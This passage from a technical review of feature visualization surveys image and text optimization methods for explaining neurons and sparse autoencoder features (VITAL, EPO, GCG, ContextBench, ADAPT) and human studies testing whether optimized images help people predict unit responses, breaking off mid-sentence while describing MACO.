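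These results are good evidence that the unit strongly influences the image, even under a strong prior, but weaker evidence about any particular detail. Scrambling and blurring are drastic changes that affect a whole class, and the generator could still add grass under a lawn mower without failing either test. All these tests used class neurons in networks with CaffeNet's architecture, which suits this generator best. For hidden neurons, the generator drew human and animal faces badly, so the absence of a clear face is weak evidence that such a neuron doesn't respond to faces.

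### Changing the objective

Most visualization methods are designed to maximize a unit's activation, which can produce images that activate it far more strongly than natural images do. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts brain activity from images. For the brain region associated with faces, the optimized images had face-like features and produced about four times the predicted response of a natural face photograph. Bladon and Bent regard these images as adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples of what the region responds to.

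*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to match the activations that real reference images produce, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. The reference images are photographs of the class when visualizing a class, or the image patches that activate the neuron most when visualizing a hidden neuron. For every channel in the network's earlier layers, the method sorts the activations from each reference image, sorts those from the image being optimized, and reduces the differences between the two lists. An image covered in repeated dog eyes would produce far more high values than a real photograph does, so the objective discourages it.

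Matching every activation would also copy the background, such as the grass around a dog. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron's response.

ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, assigned 99.9% of the new method's class images to the right class, compared with 21% of the Fourier method's. The Fourier method had directly raised the score of the right class, but evidently it often raised other scores even more. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, identified the class of 67% of the new images, 7% of the Fourier images and 69% of real photographs.

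The new method also did better in a study with 58 participants. In one task, people rated how well a hidden neuron's visualization matched its top-activating image crops. The method had used top-activating patches as its references, so a good match was likely and doesn't show that the image isolates what causes the neuron to fire. In a harder task, people described class images in their own words without seeing the class name. The new method's images again did better, leading to descriptions closer to the correct ImageNet class, but hidden neurons have no known correct label to compare descriptions with.

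*VITAL* depends on reference images, so it is much closer to dataset exemplars than the 2017 methods are. If the top patches for a unit all contain both snouts and fur, the method has to rely on its relevance estimates to distinguish the two features.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also object to looking for a single best image. They show that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). Every penalty therefore acts as a prior. A total variation penalty, for instance, gives smooth images a higher prior probability.

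The most probable item can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has somewhere around 60. Zhou and colleagues argue that an image at the peak of its distribution can be unrepresentative in the same way. They draw samples from this distribution instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

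Here p(x) is the probability of a natural image, and β sets how strongly the unit's activation influences which images are sampled. When β is zero, the samples are ordinary images. As β rises, images that excite the unit become more common.

A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise from a random start in many small steps, serves as the image prior p(x). At each step, the method predicts the finished image, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, and shifts the image slightly in that direction. Because the gradient comes from the network under study, the result is still partial evidence of what causes the unit to activate.

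Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after adjusting each competing method to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images shared a meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, a more recent Fourier method. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more with one another. But clarity and agreement don't show that a label is correct, since several people can agree on a wrong one. The researchers also acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

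### Changing what the optimization can adjust

Other methods use diffusion models but adjust something other than pixels. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that excite a unit. A language model fills in blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the vision network processes the image. The gradient passes back through all three models to a small set of adjustable numbers that influence the choice of words. The search takes about 10 minutes per class and produces readable words along with the pictures.

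Carnemolla and colleagues compared this with typing the class name into Stable Diffusion, using 30 classes and 100 images per class. For classes where they examined features of the object itself, the optimized prompts scored 88 and the class name scored 86. For those where they examined spurious features, such as a typical background, the optimized prompts scored 63 and the class name scored 43. The results varied widely between classes, but the search seems most useful for discovering that a classifier relies on something other than the named object. The method still recovered features of the right class when they inserted misleading words at the start, such as "lion" for the tiger class.

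Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are a poor tool for many hidden features, such as a fine texture with no name, because a prompt can only describe what words can express. On the DINOv3 features, DiffExplainer, an earlier prompt-based method, received an average human rating of 1.95, about the same as MACO.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies features inside a diffusion model. It applies gradient ascent to the compressed representation that the model decodes into an image. The optimization starts from an image that the model generated under the feature's influence, instead of from noise. This gives the optimization a recognizable picture to build on, but some content in the final image may be left over from the starting image without having raised the activation.

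*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network instead of optimizing each image. The network learns from CLIP's numerical summaries of photographs and the activation each photograph produces in the target unit. Training gathers strongly activating photographs around one point and weakly activating ones around another. To make a visualization, the method moves a photograph's summary towards the high-activation point, and a diffusion model draws an image from the result. The paper shows only a few artificial units, including one that appears to respond to insects on green plants.

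This method learns which pictures go with high activations and never follows the unit's gradient, so it cannot separate insects from the plants they usually sit on. Zhao and colleagues also warn that biases in CLIP and the image generator may carry over into the pictures.

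## Why text resists the same optimization, and what is used instead

Gradient ascent works well on images because a slightly altered pixel is still a pixel. A pixel can change from green to red by losing a little green and gaining a little red at each step, and the network can process every color along the way (Bäuerle and Wexler, *What does BERT dream of?*, 2020). A sentence can't change gradually from the word "green" to the word "red" because there are no words between them.

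Gradient ascent can adjust the numbers in an embedding in small steps, as easily as it adjusts pixel values. However, while a person can look at any grid of pixel values as a picture, even if it is mostly static, they can't interpret a vector of several hundred numbers unless it matches a token's embedding. BERT's 30,522 token embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and nothing in gradient ascent makes it stop at one of them.

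Regularization only has to make an optimized image look natural, but an optimized embedding must first be turned into text. Replacing each optimized vector with the nearest word's vector doesn't help much. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found that the cosine similarity between the two averaged only 0.24, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. A change that large can remove whatever was exciting the unit.

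### Mixing tokens and then forcing a choice

Poerner and colleagues tried to get around this by optimizing a mixture of words. Each word in the vocabulary has a score, the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model receives the weighted average of all the word embeddings. Gradient ascent can adjust the scores smoothly. But the best mixture may spread its weight over many words, in which case it can't be read as text and is unlike any input from training.

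To end up with a single word, the method divides the scores by a number τ, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and at 0.1 the leading word has more than 99.99% of the weight. The optimization starts at a high temperature, where it can explore mixtures of words, and then gradually lowers the temperature, a process called annealing, until one word dominates each position.

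The full version, known as the Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise:

p = softmax((log π + g) / τ), with gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ) for each word v

Here π is the list of weights from the ordinary softmax, and uᵥ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The noise takes this form so that each word's chance of having the highest noisy score equals its weight in π. At a low temperature, the model therefore receives something very close to one real word, drawn according to the current weights, and the calculation still has a gradient.

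A toy case shows how annealing can go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two-number embeddings, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.3, 0.3), and the unit's activation is the smaller of the two numbers:

f(e) = min(e₁, e₂)

A and B each give an activation of 0, and C gives 0.3, so C is the input that a researcher would want to find. Now let the optimization mix the tokens with weights a, b and c. For any given c, the best choice is to split the remaining weight equally between A and B, and the activation is then

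f = 0.5 − 0.2c

Any weight on C lowers the activation, so gradient ascent removes it and settles on half A and half B, with an activation of 0.5. As the temperature then falls, the mixture has to become either A or B alone, and the activation drops to 0. By this time C has almost no weight, so sampling with noise rarely selects it.

Taking the nearest token would have worked in this example because the mixture (0.5, 0.5) points in exactly the same direction as C, an accident of having three tokens in two dimensions. With tens of thousands of tokens in hundreds of dimensions, the nearest one is usually far away.

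### Gradient ascent on captions and on BERT

Poerner and colleagues tested the Gumbel-softmax on Imaginet, a small network trained on about 566,000 image captions paired with visual features. One part of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and another predicts visual features of the scene described. They picked 160 output neurons at random and compared optimized inputs with the most activating ones from the corpus. The Gumbel-softmax inputs activated the neurons more, and the difference was statistically significant in both parts. Free embeddings and mixtures without the noise and annealing did worse than corpus search.

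The optimized inputs also showed that the visual part largely ignores words like "a" and "and". For one neuron there, the best sequence in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48, and the best optimized one was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64. (The misspelling comes from the network's vocabulary.) Either sequence suggests a label about food, but the optimized one has no "a" or "and". Captions contain such words whether or not a neuron responds to them, so corpus search can't show this. In the part that predicts words, they sometimes remained after optimization just before the predicted word, as in "under an" for the "umbrella" neuron.

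Optimization also revealed a second trigger for a "race" neuron. The neuron's corpus example was about horse racing, while the optimized input combined horses with motorcycles. Vision researchers claim these benefits for feature visualization, but Poerner and colleagues got them from a small recurrent network trained on image captions and visual features.

BERT was much harder. Bäuerle and Wexler got unpredictable results even though they started each run from one of a neuron's ten most activating sentences in a corpus. The method could change any word, so it should have been easy to at least match the corpus. Changing one word sometimes raised the activation, and changing whole sentences succeeded less often. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.044 to 0.057, but the sentence became gibberish.

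To find out why, they took a case where the method could change only one word and tried every item in the vocabulary at that position. The word that activated the neuron most was "hands". But "hands" had received a very low weight during annealing, and the remaining candidates were three word fragments, "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. The toy example shows one way a good token can disappear like this, though the cause in BERT may have been different.

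Bäuerle and Wexler also looked at a neuron that responded strongly to "for". The words with the most similar embeddings hardly activated it, and none of the ones they displayed was among its thirty most activating words. Gradient ascent depends on activation rising as the input gets closer to one that strongly activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to one token but not to tokens with similar embeddings, there may be no slope to follow until the search has almost reached that token.

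The same technique worked better for reconstructing a sentence from the activations of an entire layer. They recorded the activations for a known sentence, then started from a random sentence and tried to match them. From the early layers they could often recover most of the sentence, and from later ones they got some near-synonyms, such as "interests" for "duties". The search may have been less likely to fail because an entire layer provides many numbers to match, while a single neuron provides only one.

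In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the optimized input be a word, arguing that it would hide any better input lying between words. They sampled 924 of BERT's 9,216 neurons, 77 from each layer, and optimized a one-token input for each, with no regularization. For comparison, they ran every word in the vocabulary through the model separately and noted which one activated each neuron most.

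The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.28 for the best words. The vectors were also unlike any word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.124 to the nearest one. For comparison, the similarity is 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit" and 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons in BERT do not encode words and that labeling them with words is unfaithful.

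A skeptic could reply that this comparison is not a reason to give up on words, because it would also discredit photographs. Images optimized without regularization activate vision neurons far more than any photograph does, and vision researchers treat that as a reason to regularize. BERT never receives vectors like these in ordinary use, so an activation of 42.5 is little evidence of what a neuron does with text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, and report that early experiments with regularizers brought the vectors closer to words. Their test also used isolated words, so a neuron that responds to a phrase would have seemed insensitive. The neurons they tested were entries in each layer's output vector, like those that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, and there is less reason to expect such entries to have individual meanings than there is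 for MLP neurons.

Their results for groups of neurons are more encouraging. For each of 100 words, they found the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word, and optimized an input for the whole group. The word nearest to the result was the original one in 67% of cases, but never when they used groups of ten neurons. The test is a little circular, since they used the word to choose the neurons. Still, it shows that continuous optimization can get close to the right word when the target is specific enough, as the layer reconstructions also suggest.

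### Searching among real tokens

More recent methods avoid the problem of converting vectors into words by considering only real tokens from the start. They still use the gradient, but only to decide which tokens are worth trying. If a token's embedding is e, replacing it with token v changes the activation by roughly

(eᵥ − e) · ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient of the activation at that position. One backward pass is enough to calculate this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

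The estimate can be badly wrong, because it assumes that the slope at the current token holds all the way to the new one. In the toy example, the gradient at A is (0, 1), so a search starting there estimates an activation of 1 for B and 0.3 for C. But B's real activation is 0. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method, therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. It then runs a sample of the shortlisted replacements through the model and keeps the best. If it sampled both B and C, it would choose C.

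GCG's results are usually gibberish, since nothing in its objective favors readable text. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term for fluency:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy of t)

The cross-entropy of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding text, so surprising text has a high value. The weight λ has the same role as in image regularization, but Thompson and colleagues found that the best value varied a lot between units. EPO therefore tries several at once:

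1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position in each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a shortlisted one.
4. Run all 256 variants through the model, and keep the best one for each value of λ.

A run repeats the last three steps 300 times and produces prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the unit moderately to strange ones that activate it strongly. The researcher then chooses among them.

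The search often gets stuck because it changes one token at a time. A two-token word may improve the prompt only when both tokens are in place, because either one alone may make the text less fluent without activating the unit. To escape, EPO restarts every 30 steps by picking a random value of λ, keeping the best prompt for that value, and discarding the other seven. Within about ten steps, the new population is usually better than the old one at every level of fluency.

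### What the search found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues first optimized prompts for the model's output, much as vision researchers optimize images for a class. When the target next word was "dog", the search tended to repeat "dog" in the prompt, so they banned the word from prompts. One fairly fluent result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", for which Pythia's most likely next word was "dog".

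They then ran EPO once on each of six MLP neurons not chosen for interpretability. The results for neuron 0 in layer 2 show the trade-off between activation and fluency. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so higher perplexity means less fluent text.

| Activation | Perplexity | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 42 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
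| 2.59 | 82 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap |
| 4.71 | 549 | HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In |
| 6.71 | 156,520 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

It would be hard to label the neuron from any of these prompts. The most fluent one doesn't activate it, and the most activating one seems to involve legal notices, or perhaps capital letters or words that run together.

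Thompson and colleagues replace each token in the prompt with 32 alternatives and record how far the activation falls. This shows which tokens cause the activation, unlike the shading on a dataset exemplar. For the layer 2 neuron, the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, while for a neuron in layer 17, earlier tokens mattered too.

The clearest success was neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases like "for example". Optimization showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", which would be rare in a dataset. It also produced combinations like "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", which suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. A researcher with only the exemplars could have written the same label, but might not have guessed this mechanism.

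The optimized prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the top 64 exemplars from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The difference was 1 to 1.5 units at a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average of 3.7 for a 12-token piece of the Pile. But the prompts came from 60 separate runs, whose highest activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Since this neuron is selective only above 5, a single run could easily have produced a prompt about something else.

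Thompson and colleagues could not tell what neuron 1000 in layer 3 did, even though optimization produced a higher activation than the best exemplar's 4.6. The prompts that activated it contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items such as "1:", and the word "depending". Unlike the "example" neuron, it seemed polysemantic even at its highest activations.

A larger comparison used random directions instead of neurons, with 50 directions in each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, optimization gave higher activations than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. With cross-entropy kept below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the average for real text, dataset search did slightly better. This is consistent with the result for the "example" neuron, which had many more runs. Random directions also may not have a particular trigger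 for a search to find.

### Optimizing text for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features are more promising targets than neurons because they are more likely to have one meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods of generating text that activates such features, using 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features vary in how often they fire, how many different words trigger them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

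Graham and colleagues also extended EPO to change more than one token at a time. *EPO-Assist* shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 steps and adds its suggestions to the population. Every 15 steps, *EPO-Inpainting* keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and a random selection of the others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Both methods use the language model to help repair the text, then continue the gradient search from the result.

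Among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, those from ordinary EPO activated the feature more than the top dataset exemplars did for 95% of features, and those from EPO-Inpainting did so for 97%. EPO-Inpainting also beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features. GPT-4o, which was given the exemplars and an automatically written label, beat the exemplars on only 17%. This is some evidence that a label and a few examples are not enough to work out what would activate a feature most, although GPT-4o could not test its prompts on the model.

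These win rates look much better than the results for random directions, but the fluency limit is also much looser. A cross-entropy of 9 means that the language model gave each token a probability of about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 400 at a cross-entropy of 6. Graham and colleagues chose the range to match human-written text and found that people's fluency ratings closely followed cross-entropy on a sample, but text near the upper limit is still unlikely to read well.

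Two of their examples show how optimized text can correct a label. The exemplars for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature fired mostly on the number "1", but its automatic label was misleading. Using that label, GPT-4o wrote text that barely activated the feature, while EPO, which was not given the label, produced prompts that activated it.

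In 2026, Cardoso and colleagues tested a larger set of 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, builds several groups of starting prompts word by word instead of using random tokens. It chooses likely continuations and keeps those that activate the feature most. It then improves the prompts by replacing tokens, guided partly by gradients and partly by what the language model considers likely. By default, the groups don't compete with each other, so one early success can't take over the search. ADAPT's prompts gave higher activations than GCG's on 70% of features, EPO's on 79%, and those of BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84%.

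GCG also beat EPO on 63% of features, which seems to contradict *ContextBench*, where EPO beat GCG on 92%. The ranking depends on whether readable text is required or only preferred. *ContextBench* counted only prompts within the fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, and their version of GCG improved six prompts independently while EPO worked on one population.

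Cardoso and colleagues also checked how well the gradient predicts which replacements will help. They ranked the candidate tokens by gradient and recorded which ones raised the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, though the top ranks included a disproportionate share of the large improvements. The gradient also underestimated the effect of some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

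Optimization can also find text that is hard to find by searching a dataset, such as text that activates two features at once. Cardoso and colleagues combined a feature for the Marvel films with one for magnets and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Some pairs had no solution because their triggers were mutually exclusive. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses EPO to search for fluent prompts that move the model's internal state away from directions that represent a persona.

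### Optimizing the label instead of the input

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, optimize the label instead of the input text. They ask a language model whether each word in a text is an example of some concept. The concept starts as a mixture of tokens, and gradient descent adjusts the mixture's weights so that the answers better match the feature's activations. A penalty on entropy, which is high when the weight is spread over many tokens, pushes the mixture towards one token. Another penalty discourages words that would be unnatural in the concept's place in the question.

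For a feature that fired on animals, the label settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For one that fired on mammals, it settled on "mamm". For Chinese text, the label remained a mixture of uninformative tokens for a while, then suddenly switched to the Chinese word for "Chinese". The method failed on palindromes because the language model couldn't reliably identify them even when given the right label. All these features were artificial, with activations of exactly 0 or 1. The method can also only produce one-token labels, so it couldn't produce a label such as "phrases that introduce an example".

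*SAEExplainer* (2026) skips the search and trains a language model to turn a feature's vector directly into a written explanation, using activation scores to improve the explanations. This gives the researcher a label but no new input to examine.

### Slower, less consistent and harder to read

Feature visualization can now be done on language models, but it takes more computation per unit than it does on images. Each step of gradient ascent on an image adjusts every pixel using one forward and one backward pass. EPO changes at most one token in each prompt per step, and it needs 256 forward passes to choose those changes, or about 77,000 over a full run. A run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on Pythia-12B, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds on the much smaller Gemma model. At 80 seconds per run, one GPU would need about nine months to run EPO once for every MLP neuron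 in GPT-2 XL.

One run may not be enough, either. Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from identical starting prompts on 50 features, most of them difficult. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the top exemplar's activation, purely because of random choices during the search. Starting from a prompt written by a language model also led to better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Image optimization depends on its starting point too, but an image run that stops early usually contains some recognizable texture, whereas a text search that never finds the key token may produce nothing useful.

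There is only weak evidence that making the text more fluent makes it easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations were rated higher, with a correlation of 0.65, and most prompts that activated a feature more strongly than its top exemplar were interpretable even when they were ungrammatical. However, the raters could see a label and the exemplars next to each prompt, so they only had to recognize a known pattern, which is easier than working it out from the prompt alone.

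Some tokens in an optimized prompt may have no effect on the model's output. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes work by Rakotonirina and colleagues, who found several such filler tokens in prompts optimized with GCG. Random starting tokens can remain because the search never found a better replacement. A reader who assumes that every token is there for a reason will see patterns in these leftover tokens, so a check like Thompson and colleagues' token-by-token replacement is worth the extra computation.

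Fluent prompts can also succeed for an unintended reason. In another *ContextBench* task, the methods had to rewrite part of a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that "rash", meaning "hasty", became the likely next word. EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the medical meaning likely instead. A person can catch this because the words are familiar, but it is harder to notice when the target is a neuron whose meaning nobody knows.

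Models may also process optimized text differently from ordinary text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* also cites a study by Kervadec and colleagues, which found that, in two models, optimized prompts tended to activate different internal pathways from natural language. Those prompts were optimized for the model's output, so the finding may not apply to prompts optimized for a single neuron. If it does, an optimized prompt could activate a neuron by a route that ordinary text never uses, and the label would need checking on real sentences.

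Dataset search takes much less compute than EPO for large surveys, but EPO can be worth running when a researcher wants to understand just one or two puzzling neurons. A few dozen runs take an hour or two and may turn up a misspelling or a combination of phrases that a search through millions of tokens would miss.

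## Which tool helps people predict a neuron's response

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will respond to new inputs. Researchers can therefore compare dataset exemplars with feature visualizations even for hidden units, which have no known correct label. They show people one kind of image or the other, ask them to predict the unit's responses, and count how many predictions are correct.

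Borowski and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment. In each trial, a participant looked at reference images for a unit and at two new photographs, known as queries. One query strongly activated the unit, and the other was among the photographs that activated it least. The participant had to pick the strongly activating one. "Don't know" was not an option, so someone who guessed every time would score about 50%. If a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

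score = k + (1 − k) / 2

A score of 92% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 84% of the time, and a score of 67% to knowing it 34% of the time. The conversion is rough because people can also be half sure, or sure and wrong.

For channel 212, the hypothetical dog fur unit, the references could be nine photographs of dogs or nine optimized images of wavy brown strands. The queries could be images of a spaniel and a fire engine.

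### Photographs against optimized images

Borowski and colleagues used channels from InceptionV1 and made their optimized images with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Of these, 36 were drawn at random from across the network and nine were chosen because they looked easy to interpret. The references for each channel were nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They were ImageNet photographs in some trials and optimized images in others, and some trials had no references.

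Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images, compared with close to chance without references. They did better with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, choosing correctly 92% of the time.

When participants answered correctly, they were also faster with photographs than with optimized images, by about 3.7 seconds on average, and much more likely to call themselves very confident. This experiment shows no sign that vivid optimized images make researchers too sure of their labels. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimized images were, with an average rating close to neutral, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

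The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and 80 randomly sampled channels. This time the researchers varied how many references people saw and whether these included weakly activating images. Participants did better with photographs in all four arrangements. A later paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), includes an online repeat of the first experiment with 130 people for each kind of reference.

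| Participants | References for each channel | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, in the lab | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| 23 people, in the lab | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| 23 people, in the lab | one strong | 73% | 64% |
| 260 people, online | nine strong, nine weak | 84% | 65% |

(The abstract of the 2020 paper gives 65% rather than 64% for a single optimized image.)

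The difference may be larger than the best-known result, 92% against 82%. With the same number of references, the gap was 19 percentage points in both the second experiment and the online repeat. Scores for optimized images varied more between the two lab experiments than scores for photographs, perhaps because the experiments used different channels.

Experts and lay people in the second experiment had similar scores, and both did better with photographs. Experts who had used feature visualization had no consistent advantage over other experts.

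Borowski and colleagues also checked whether hand-picked channels give too favorable an impression of feature visualization, since published examples are often hand-picked. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels than on the random ones, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two kinds of reference. With only nine hand-picked channels and ten participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations on the hand-picked channels too.

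Results varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimized images, while nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to be sure about any one channel, but optimized images may still be the better tool for some units. Borowski and colleagues thought that channels tended to be hard to predict when their reference images were very varied.

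Optimized images may have performed worse than photographs because they are too extreme. They activated the channels about ten times as strongly. When the researchers stopped the optimization once the activation matched that of a photograph, the images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable features, so stopping earlier is unlikely to help on its own.

### Whether the task favored photographs

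The queries were photographs, which may have given photographic references an unfair advantage. The strongly activating query and references came from the same ranked list, so a participant could match a photograph of a dog with nine other dog photographs without knowing that the unit responds to fur.

Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. They add that supporters of feature visualization claim it isolates more precisely what a unit responds to because it isn't limited to natural images. If so, that precision should help people make predictions about photographs.

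The reply justifies using natural queries but doesn't address the problem of matching. If the queries are a spaniel and a fire engine, a participant who thinks channel 212 detects dogs will do as well as one who knows it detects fur. Optimized images are supposed to help people distinguish those two labels, but this task rarely requires them to.

The task was also easy because the queries came from opposite ends of the activation range. The weakly activating query was one of the 20 photographs with the lowest activations out of 50,000. The strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th (a coding error had shifted it down the list), which is still within the top 0.3%. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme queries to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. They warn that optimized images may be less helpful when the queries have more similar activations.

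Weakly activating references make the task easier still. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows a trial in which they make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant can rule out the picture of corn and choose the other query, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only how well people understand the unit, this change should reduce their scores to 50%.

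Some participants in the first lab experiment said they had used this kind of elimination, so the second experiment included trials without weakly activating references. Photographs still did better in those trials, with 73% against 64% when people saw a single reference. Elimination probably raised the scores in the other trials, but it can't fully explain the gap.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

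Comments on the 2020 paper, including some from Olah, helped prompt a second study, according to its project page. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to test the claim that optimization shows what causes a unit to activate. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens when it disappears from the image. They prepared each trial as follows:

1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the unit.
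2. Cover part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide, which hides about 16% of the picture, and try every possible position.
3. Keep the two copies with the highest and lowest activations.
4. Ask a participant which copy activates the unit more.

For channel 212, the square might cover the dog's flank in one copy and its snout in the other. Knowing that the unit responds to dogs is no longer enough, because both copies show the same dog. A participant who knows that the unit responds to fur should choose the copy with the covered snout. Optimized images should therefore have an advantage here if they separate the features that cause a response from those that only occur alongside them.

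The study covered 18 InceptionV1 channels. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowdworkers and analyzed the answers of 250 who passed checks on attention and effort. They divided these people equally among five conditions:

- nine optimized images;
- nine strongly activating photographs;
- five photographs and four optimized images;
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit;
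- no references.

People who saw only optimized images chose correctly 67% of the time. Those in the three conditions with photographs were correct 66% to 67% of the time, and those with no references 60%. (The paper's abstract gives 68% for optimized images, but its results section and the project page give 67%.) People did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four.

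People scored 60% without references, so they could often guess from the photograph alone. Simply choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied part of the picture, such as plain sky, was correct 63% of the time. People who saw nine optimized images scored only four points higher than this rule, which ignores the unit.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. The covered photographs also weren't strange enough to make the network process them differently, since its top five predictions usually still overlapped with those for the original.

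This is evidence against a large causal advantage for optimized images, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The margin of error, at two standard errors, was three to five points for each condition and about five or six points for the difference between two conditions. That is nearly as large as the seven-point benefit of having references. The study would probably not have detected a three-point advantage for optimized images over photographs.

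The square was also imprecise. Its size and shape were fixed, so it could hide both the fur and part of the snout, or only some of the fur. Moving the square sometimes changed the activation only slightly, and people tended to do better when the change was larger. Scores varied a lot between channels and were below chance for one of them. Some failures may have come from trials that no reference image could have made easy.

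Even so, the result is a problem for the usual argument for feature visualization. That argument is about how an optimized image is made, and it doesn't follow that a person looking at the image will recognize what matters and find it in a photograph. People who saw only optimized images agreed relatively little about which copy to choose, which suggests that they interpreted the same images differently.

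### A newer method for larger networks

Both studies tested only the 2017 method, on a fairly small network. That method often fails on larger networks, where its images fill with fine, repetitive patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO to deal with this.

MACO, like the 2017 method, optimizes an image's waves instead of its pixels. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall. Together they form one complex number:

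z = r · e^(iφ)

The 2017 method adjusts both. Fel and colleagues used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, these images had much more energy in the fine waves than real photographs do. MACO prevents this by fixing every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs, so that only the phases can change:

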